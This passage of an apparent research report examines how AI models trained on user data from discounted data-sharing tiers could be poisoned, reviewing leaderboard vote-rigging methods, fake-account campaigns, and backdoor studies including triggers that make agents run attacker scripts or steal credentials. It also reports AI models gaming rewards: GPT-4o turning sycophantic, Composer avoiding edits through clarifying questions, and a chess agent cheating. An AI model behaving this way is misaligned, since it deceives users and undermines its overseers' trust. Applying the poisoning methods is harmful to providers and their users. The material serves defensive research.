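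Tighter budgets could lead more companies to accept the discount. Pylon spent years encouraging its employees to use more AI but has now begun to set spending limits and require approval for extra use, according to Fortune's *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won't* (2026). Narayanan thinks Meta's offer may make businesses work out more carefully which data are really confidential, InternetUA reports. A company that did so could send its open-source work to the discounted tier and keep the rest private.

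Spending limits may also tempt employees to use cheap personal accounts for company work. *Nadella's half-drawn ledger* (Singh) cites a LayerX survey in which 77% of employees who used AI at work had pasted company data into a chatbot. LayerX sells security software, so it benefits from alarming figures. Pasting text into a chatbot is also different from running an agent on a repository. Still, some code from employers that refuse the discount probably reaches the data-sharing tiers.

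The consumer experiments are a limited guide to how developers will behave. In Lin's experiment, the person who decided also disclosed the data and received the money. In a company, an administrator decides, the developers disclose the data, and the company keeps the saving. One administrator's decision can add or remove thousands of developers, so opt-in among employees may change in large steps. The experiments are a better guide to people who pay for their own tokens, but even they may find the consequences of sharing harder to judge than Lin's participants did. Lin described a single use of the data in plain language, whereas a developer often doesn't know which files an agent has sent.

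If large companies mostly stay out, the opt-in rate will be much lower for some kinds of work than for others. Suppose that only 1% of honest users who work on banking software share their sessions. If attackers were 0.01% of the users in that field, they would be about 1% of its contributors, 20 times the figure for the whole tier in the earlier example. Attackers can also choose their field, and the terms don't stop them from inventing a bank's codebase. A provider that gave extra weight to its few banking sessions to make its data more representative would also give extra weight to the attackers' sessions.

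## What live systems show about skewed and manipulated feedback

Some users who agree to share data may never react to the model's answers, and others react for their own reasons. Researchers and companies have observed this in live systems, where ordinary feedback sometimes pushed models in directions nobody wanted. Deliberate manipulation is harder to observe. Researchers have simulated it on a public ranking of models, and Anthropic has caught competitors using thousands of fake accounts, though not to manipulate feedback.

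### What users praise and complain about

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback in two public collections of chat logs. One, WildChat, resembles a data-sharing tier because its makers gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for their conversations. The other, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

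The researchers read each message after the user's first and judged whether it praised the previous answer or showed that the answer had fallen short, for example by rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake or asking for missing information. In 34 hand-labelled WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward contained feedback. Praise was rare. About half of the feedback came from the fifth message or later, so people who have long conversations supply much of it. The sample is small and excludes conversations that ended after one question, so feedback must be less common in the logs as a whole.

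The definition is also broad. One of the paper's examples of implicit feedback is a user asking the model to label an axis on a plot. The user may have been dissatisfied, or may have thought of the label only after seeing the plot. Developers often make such requests, and a provider that treats each one as a complaint will penalise good work.

Automating the labeling adds more errors. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label whole conversations, it caught only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Cursor counts dissatisfied follow-ups when it trains Composer, but Jackson and colleagues give no error rate for that count.

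Liu and colleagues then used automatic labelling to compare prompts that led to praise, prompts that led to complaints and a random sample, with a thousand of each from each collection. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best written, perhaps because users were pleased to get a good answer to a demanding question. In LMSYS they were the worst written, and many came from people trying to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. When the model went along with a harmful request, these users praised it to encourage it to keep complying.

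A provider that rewarded every praised answer would therefore teach its next model to comply with some harmful requests. The jailbreakers may never have thought about the next model, but an attacker targeting it could behave in exactly the same way, and the provider would have trouble using its logs to tell the two groups apart.

Training on the feedback had mixed results. The researchers first tried preference tuning based on the praise and complaints, and tested the models on WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users. The score of Vicuna-7B, a small open model, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 after training on WildChat feedback. Mistral-7B started out much weaker and improved, mostly with the WildChat data.

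Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini use each user's complaint to rewrite the disappointing answer, then fine-tuned both small models on the rewrites. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint. Training on the rewrites gave better results in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 simpler questions, but worse results in all four on WildBench. They suggest that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

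These were small chat models, and a company with far more data and a better detector could get better results, as Cursor did. But the first method is the obvious way to use praise and complaints, and it made one of the two models worse at hard questions even without an attacker.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

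OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update partly to users' ratings. OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new reward probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

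It is unclear how much of the shift came from the ratings, because the same update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated these effects. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits the ratings explanation but doesn't test it.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. It did well on the company's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust the users. The trial relied on signals such as thumbs-up clicks, so it partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded. If a provider used contributors' reactions both to train a coding model and to decide whether to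 release it, a group of dishonest contributors could influence both steps.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong." He also believed this was the first time OpenAI had used such a reward. OpenAI's earlier post describes ratings as a normal part of how it shapes its models, so perhaps only this use of them was new.

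Emmett Shear, quoted on the same page, wants companies to stop training models on rewards from users, because he expects a model rewarded for pleasing people to learn to manipulate them. He isn't worried about a model that cheats on a maths problem, since it just produces technically correct answers that don't hold up.

### Coding models trained on live use

Cursor takes nearly the opposite view. In their report on Composer, Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. A model that games a simulation gets a higher score, but if it games its users, they get annoyed and Cursor can then fix the reward.

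This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, since flattery doesn't make a broken program run. It is weaker for faults that take time to appear. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole can go unnoticed for months. If the secure and insecure versions of a function both pass their tests, users will probably keep either one.

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, its autocomplete model. Tab predicts a developer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the developer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

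0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and making none otherwise. The actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. The model it released in September 2025 (date from C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same amount of use (0.79 × 1.28), so nearly all of the benefit came from showing people fewer unwanted suggestions.

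Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in two hours. Someone who sent 1,000 requests in that time would account for 0.003% of them. That would give them very little influence over Tab's general behavior, but an attacker might care only about a rare situation, such as code that uses an obscure library, where there might be few responses from honest users to outweigh the attacker's. The attacker could still only accept or reject Tab's suggestions, so Tab would have to produce the desired code at least occasionally for the attacker to reinforce it.

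Rewards taken from users can also go wrong because they measure something slightly different from what the company wants. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the share of suggestions that users accepted. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, it later realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. It therefore also began to measure how much of the suggested code users kept. The new model increased accepted and retained code by 20%.

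Composer also found a loophole. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor's engineers do want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward put no limit on its questions. They noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

Frequent updates make it harder for an attacker to manipulate a model through ratings. Cursor wants feedback on the version it is currently training, because feedback on older versions makes the training less reliable. The attacker may therefore have to rate each new version, several times a day. Text planted in a session, however, could remain useful for fine-tuning much later.

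Cursor is also considering versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work. Each version would learn from fewer people, so one dishonest user would have more influence on it. But if only a company's own staff could train its version, outsiders could not manipulate its feedback.

It isn't clear how much of Composer's progress comes from live feedback. In the live-traffic test of Composer 1.5, users kept a few per cent more edits and sent a few per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes that later model's improvements to larger-scale training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. If live feedback is only a small part of training, dishonest feedback may have little effect.

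### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

Researchers can use Chatbot Arena to study dishonest feedback at scale because its operators have published large numbers of votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals which models they were. A high rank is good publicity, so AI companies have a motive to cheat.

The ranking gives each model a score and assumes that the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. For models *a* and *b* with scores *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, the probability that *a* wins is

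1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)/400))

A model 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes.

To promote a model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, found that this is easy. The researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on the words in them. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most of the models more than 95% of the time.

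The researchers then used past votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the target model seems to be one of the two models, assuming the attacker can identify it with 95% accuracy.

| Target model | Votes it already had | Change in rank | Attacker's votes | Attacker's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19,307 | 4th to 5th | 163 | 10,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 20,071 | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
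| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 77,509 | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47,703 | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The attacker sends around 65 prompts for every vote because the target rarely appears. *InterPol* (2026) found in later simulations that a better method of recognising models reduces this number.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided most of this waste by voting on every pair. When the model ranked just above the target loses to a third model, its score drops, and the target can overtake it without appearing in the vote. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes, this method could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of new votes. With 20,000 votes, it raised the target by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target.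 The larger figure assumes that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess, two versions of the method gained an average of five and three places.

Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users during the attack reduced the attacker's gain by only about one place on average. But that was a small addition to a record of more than a million votes, so we can't tell from this result what would happen if honest users greatly outnumbered the attacker from the start.

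Min and colleagues also tested ways to catch the attacker. An attacker who abstains whenever the target is missing makes the same choice many times in a row, and suspending users after 100 identical choices in a row removed 80% of the attacker's gain. Another defence flags users whose votes are unlikely to have come from ordinary people. It worked against one version of the method until the attacker began voting normally about 20% of the time. That lowered the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

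The third defence discarded votes for the weaker model when past results made its victory unlikely. It doesn't depend on identifying users, so it should still work when the attacker has many accounts. But even at the strictest setting tested, the attacker gained six or seven places. The defence also discards honest votes from people who preferred the weaker model's answer. A coding provider that filtered ratings this way would lose reports of the cases in which its expectations about the model were wrong.

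The first research team told the operators of Chatbot Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with them. The operators already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and they were adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from bots. The team estimated that the defences substantially raised the cost of an attack. In January 2025 the operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

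*Leaderboard Hacking*, a study from November 2026, still found weaknesses in the kind of ranking the site uses. In tests on Chatbot Arena data, the ranking could be manipulated through dishonest votes, through which models entered it, or through which prompts people used. Manipulation through prompts could be especially hard to detect, because every vote can be honest. A contributor to a coding model could similarly choose tasks that one library handles well and then rate the results truthfully. The study used a smaller set of votes than the full ranking and didn't test the live site.

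In some ways, a contributor on a discounted tier would have an easier job than these attackers. Contributors don't have to guess which model they are using, and they can rate every answer. But Chatbot Arena feeds each accepted vote into a known formula and publishes the result, while a contributor doesn't know whether the provider will use a rating and may have to wait for the next model to find out whether it had any effect.

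### Thousands of fake accounts

The simulations assume that an attacker can get enough accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives evidence that this is possible. It accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models. The accounts produced more than 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 each. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these, many of them about coding and tool use.

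These companies wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic doesn't accuse them of trying to influence Claude.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies bought access through proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to spot. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. An account limit would only slow down an attacker with access to such a network.

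Anthropic identified the campaigns largely by their coordination. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at the same times. Many prompts looked harmless individually, and the pattern became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

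A poisoning campaign might be harder to detect than a copying campaign. Copying a model takes a huge number of answers, whereas Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents in their main experiments. An attacker with 24,000 accounts could submit 250 sessions by using about 1% of the accounts once each. The attacker would need to submit more than 250, since the provider wouldn't select every session for training, but could still avoid the heavy, repetitive traffic that exposed the copiers. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most. It has also built tools to detect coordination between accounts, which might also help detect poisoning if the attacker reuses payment methods or software.

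None of these companies reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning any model through user data. OpenAI doesn't attribute GPT-4o's sycophancy to an attack, and Composer found the loopholes in its reward without an attacker's help. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days because it affected ordinary conversations across ChatGPT. Most users would never see a backdoor that appeared only with a rare trigger, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has planted one.

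## Experiments that place poisoned examples directly in training data

In most poisoning experiments, researchers put the poisoned examples directly into the training data, which a contributor can't do. These results are an upper bound on what a contributor could do with the same kind of poison, though someone may invent a more effective kind.

Some researchers study a more powerful attacker, who runs the training and hands over a finished model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning and distinguishes it from data poisoning, which is all that contributors to a data-sharing tier can do.

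### Insecure code

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack on code models that made two autocomplete models suggest insecure settings, such as an encryption mode that reveals which blocks of a message are identical. Fine-tuning a model based on GPT-2 on poisoned files raised the chance that this mode was its top suggestion from 0% to 100%. The researchers could also aim the attack at one project, which the model recognised from details such as an author's name at the top of each file. In one such test, the insecure mode became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the chosen project and almost never elsewhere.

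These poisoned files contain the insecure code, so an ordinary security scanner can find them. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) avoided detection by hiding the code in docstrings, the comments that describe a function, which scanners usually skip. They poisoned 0.2% of the data used to fine-tune a model with 350 million parameters. On 41% of the relevant prompts, the model then suggested the insecure code at least once in ten attempts, about as often as when the researchers left the code in plain view. In a second version of the attack, no poisoned example contained the most suspicious word. The model learned to copy that word from elsewhere in the developer's file, and the success rate fell to 20%.

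*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) introduced CodeBreaker, which uses GPT-4 to rewrite insecure code so that scanners and language models miss the flaw. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code depending on the year stated in the prompt. That backdoor survived later safety training, and Souly and colleagues note that it survived better in larger models. However, no contributor could fine-tune a model as Hubinger and colleagues did.

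The best recent result on insecure code also comes from model poisoning. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used the formatting of a developer's code as the trigger. Many projects run automatic formatters, so the developer's own files would set off the backdoor without the attacker touching the prompt. When the trigger was present, a poisoned version of the open 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code with one type of flaw 95% of the time. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by only a few per cent.

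This took a lot of work. The researchers generated training sets of about 13,600 to 32,700 samples, depending on the flaw, and then fine-tuned the model twice, first to match the style of the code in the prompt and then to write vulnerable code when that style was the trigger. They had tried training on vulnerable code from open-source projects, but it was poorly written and did too many different things. A smaller training set might have worked, but a contributor who just submitted a lot of bad code would probably achieve little.

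### 250 poisoned documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a large model, that share is a huge amount of text, so poisoning seemed less practical as models grew. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters.

The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each of the 24 combinations three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

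To test the backdoor, the researchers added the trigger to 300 new prompts and measured the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text was. An increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the normal training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

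In the German experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The examples were less effective when many fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, a provider would not weaken the attack by scattering the poisoned sessions among honest ones.

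Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and a sudden switch to German partly because both are easy to measure in a half-trained model. Writing a subtle security flaw that fits the surrounding code is much harder for a model to learn. The pretraining experiments don't show how many poisoned documents that would take, and 250 could be far too few.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They summarised the results with a formula for the attack success rate, where *n* is the size of the training set and *k* is the number of poisoned examples:

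0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

According to this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one shouldn't be extrapolated to much larger sets.

They also poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, the model switched to German more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the size of the training set. The attack took 20 poisoned examples at the highest setting and 90 at the lowest. A contributor could not know which setting the provider used.

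### How well backdoors survive clean training

A provider normally keeps training a model after any one batch of user data, which can gradually remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. They also fine-tuned Llama with the poisoned examples first, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards removed nearly all of the poison's effect.

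Training that targets the bad behaviour weakens a backdoor much faster. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell below 30%. Similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew that the backdoor produced German, and a provider that doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write examples to correct it.

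In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that later clean training barely affected. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into command-line agents with clean supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker. One of the triggers was a company's name in a file path, which could easily occur on that company's computers.

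In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and on 92.7% at the end. A prompt counted as a success if the agent ran the command in any of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. With a rare string as the trigger, the final figure was 10.5%. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion.

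The form of the poison mattered even more. Some documents were sample conversations in which an agent saw the trigger and ran the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time when the poison was in conversations and 92.7% of the time when it was in prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a model's habitual responses but leaves intact what it learned as fact.

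Agents often read notes like these. If a provider used whole sessions for pretraining, a contributor could supply the prose through a project's files, without getting the model to write anything. This is an inference, because Hu and colleagues put their documents into a collection of web text. They also used about 500,000 documents, far more than 250.

### Number or share

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare-string trigger. At 0.1% of the training data, the agent ran the command on 20.0% of prompts in the run they used for comparison. This fell to 0.8% when they cut the poison to 0.01%, and it was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The slight rise is probably noise, as they trained only one model at each of the lower levels. The training data stayed the same size throughout, so the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share, and either could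 explain the sharp drop.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples (25 to 3,181) separately from the number of clean ones (795 to 3,181). The poisoned examples were meant to teach the agent to do its normal work but also send the user's credentials to the attacker once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned this reliably, even when they made up nearly half of the training set, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did.

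This supports Souly and colleagues, though it is a weaker test because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Near the threshold, success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7% across four runs that differed only in their random seed, so an attacker who gets one chance at a provider's next model couldn't count on the average result.

| Experiment | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples | Other training data | Result |
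|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 250 | Up to 260 billion tokens | Worked at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Replies in German | 50 to 90 | Up to 100,000 examples | More than 80% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Hidden theft of credentials | About 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 examples | Often 90% or more |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare string | Running the attacker's script | 2,500 | 100 billion tokens | 1.4% in 32 attempts |
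| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, rare string | Running the attacker's script | About 500,000 | 100 billion tokens | 20.0% in 32 attempts |

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs clearly depends on the behaviour, the stage of training and the form of the poison. But Souly and colleagues found that, for a given attack, the number stays nearly constant as the clean data grows.

Clean data can do little to remove a backdoor when its trigger is rare. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on the examples it is given. Honest sessions don't contain the trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors in them for training to correct. Millions of honest sessions can therefore leave the backdoor mostly intact. It may still fade, as the German one did, because training on other data gradually changes weights that the backdoor uses.

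A broad shift in behaviour has no such protection. Suppose an attacker submits 250 sessions in which the agent chooses the attacker's date library, and 10,000 honest sessions also involve dates but use other libraries. A model that learned to match these frequencies would choose the attacker's library about 2.4% of the time. But if the attacker picked an obscure programming language with only 100 honest sessions about dates, the model would choose it 71% of the time in that language. The effect depends on the attacker's share of examples of the same situation, so a situation that honest users rarely meet works much like a trigger.

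Pallakonda and colleagues saw both effects in the same experiment. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor stole credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The clean data taught the models not to steal credentials without the trigger but didn't stop them from stealing with it, which is what an attacker wants.

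Some attacks do depend on the share of the data that is poisoned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that made a model comply with any harmful request. Phantom Transfer, an attack that hides a preference in ordinary-looking answers, also depends on the share. The finding that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is therefore best established for simple behaviours with a rare trigger.

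### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The poisoned examples so far have contained or described the bad behaviour, but in subliminal learning a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Clarke and colleagues credit the discovery to Cloud and colleagues (2026). In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. They delete the instruction, remove any list that contains anything but numbers, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model, called the student, on the rest. The student then names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before.

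The usual explanation assumes that the two models started with the same weights. The preference for owls changes the first model, the teacher, in many small ways, some of which affect the numbers it writes. Training the student to imitate those numbers pushes its weights in roughly the direction from the original model to the teacher. Because the student started with the same weights, moving in that direction also brings it closer to preferring owls. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would push in some other direction. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between unrelated models.

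Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference for an animal without sharing its starting model, but the effect is much weaker. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students preferred the target animal more strongly than every control did, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among them. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, only 19% of the students beat every control, typically by 0.8 points.

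Tang and colleagues also showed that the frequencies of the teacher's numbers can carry part of the signal on their own. They generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so someone reading the lists would have no reason to remove any of them. In three versions of the small model, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In larger models, they produced 5% to 36%.

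More complicated traits can pass this way too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and had it write 90,000 lists of numbers. A student trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. In another experiment, the teacher was an agent that cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

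In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which contain far more information than the text alone. Dubiński and colleagues used 4.5 million lists to transfer the backdoor through text. Sessions contain only text unless the provider also records its model's probabilities.

None of these experiments involved a data-sharing tier, but the tiers may meet the main condition, which is that the teacher and student models start from the same weights. The provider's earlier model acts as the teacher because it writes the answers in a session, and the next model may share its starting weights. A contributor can't retrain the provider's model, but the teacher in the owl experiment was only instructed to love owls, and any contributor can give a coding agent the same instruction.

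The instruction is also the weak point of such an attack. The researchers deleted it before training the student, but a provider's record of the session would include it. If the provider trained on the full record, the model would mostly learn to follow an instruction to love owls, which it could do already. The attack would be more plausible if the provider trained on only the requests and answers, without the user's standing instructions. It would probably fail if the provider trained its next model from scratch with new starting weights.

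### Clean data that strengthens poison

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a poison hardly works until someone adds clean data. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy is supposed to make it stronger.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model, to reply only in German. They then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with one particular name, which served as the trigger. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples never replied in German, even to that user. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. Trained on the mixture, the model replied in German to 72% of the prompts with the trigger name and to none of the others.

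The extra training time doesn't explain this. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps, the model still never used German. With 20 times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, the model replied in German at most 4% of the time.

The same thing happened without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer requests from the trigger user with obsolete nineteenth-century bird names. With 600 such examples, at most 10% of its answers to general questions sounded as if they came from that century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the share for the trigger user rose to 71.9%.

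They explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example has two features that could account for the trait: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Training tends to change a model as little as possible. The task affects the whole prompt and the name is only one word, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change. The model therefore learns something like "be German when continuing lists". This doesn't show in ordinary conversations, which don't involve continuing lists.

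The clean examples rule this out. They have the same task without the trait, so only the name is left to account for the difference. Conversations can contain the name, and the German appears. With *k* poisoned and *m* clean examples, the regression predicts that the student will show this fraction of the teacher's trait:

1 / (1 + *c*/*k* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

Here *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the formula gives about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With 100 poisoned examples and the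 same matching clean data, the result is only 6%.

The experiments follow the same pattern. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. Replacing only half of them weakened the effect, and removing the names from all the examples eliminated it. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones before it began to learn the backdoor. Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, needed a few thousand in a training set of 30,000.

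The regression can't explain how Gemma learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The researchers tested only small models this way, and nearly always trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They haven't tried pretraining.

On a data-sharing tier, honest contributors could unknowingly supply the matching clean data. If an attacker planted a trait in sessions about fixing dates, other people's sessions about dates would provide the contrast. This is an inference, and the attacker would still have to hide the instruction, but it suggests that testing suspicious sessions by training a model on them alone could mislead a provider.

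Beyond some point, however, more clean data may protect the provider. In the experiment with lists, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The experiment used batches of 128 examples, so this happened when less than about 0.8% of the data was poisoned. If an attacker got 500 sessions into a training set of a million, 0.05% of the data would be poisoned.

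## Experiments in which the attacker has only a user's access

A user who reaches a model through a chat window controls only the prompt and the rating, so an attacker who wants a particular answer in the training data has to get the model to write it.

### Who writes the answer

Coding tools give users more control than a chat window does. A developer can edit the code a model writes before keeping it, and if the provider trains on the edited version, the developer has written part of the answer the model learns from.

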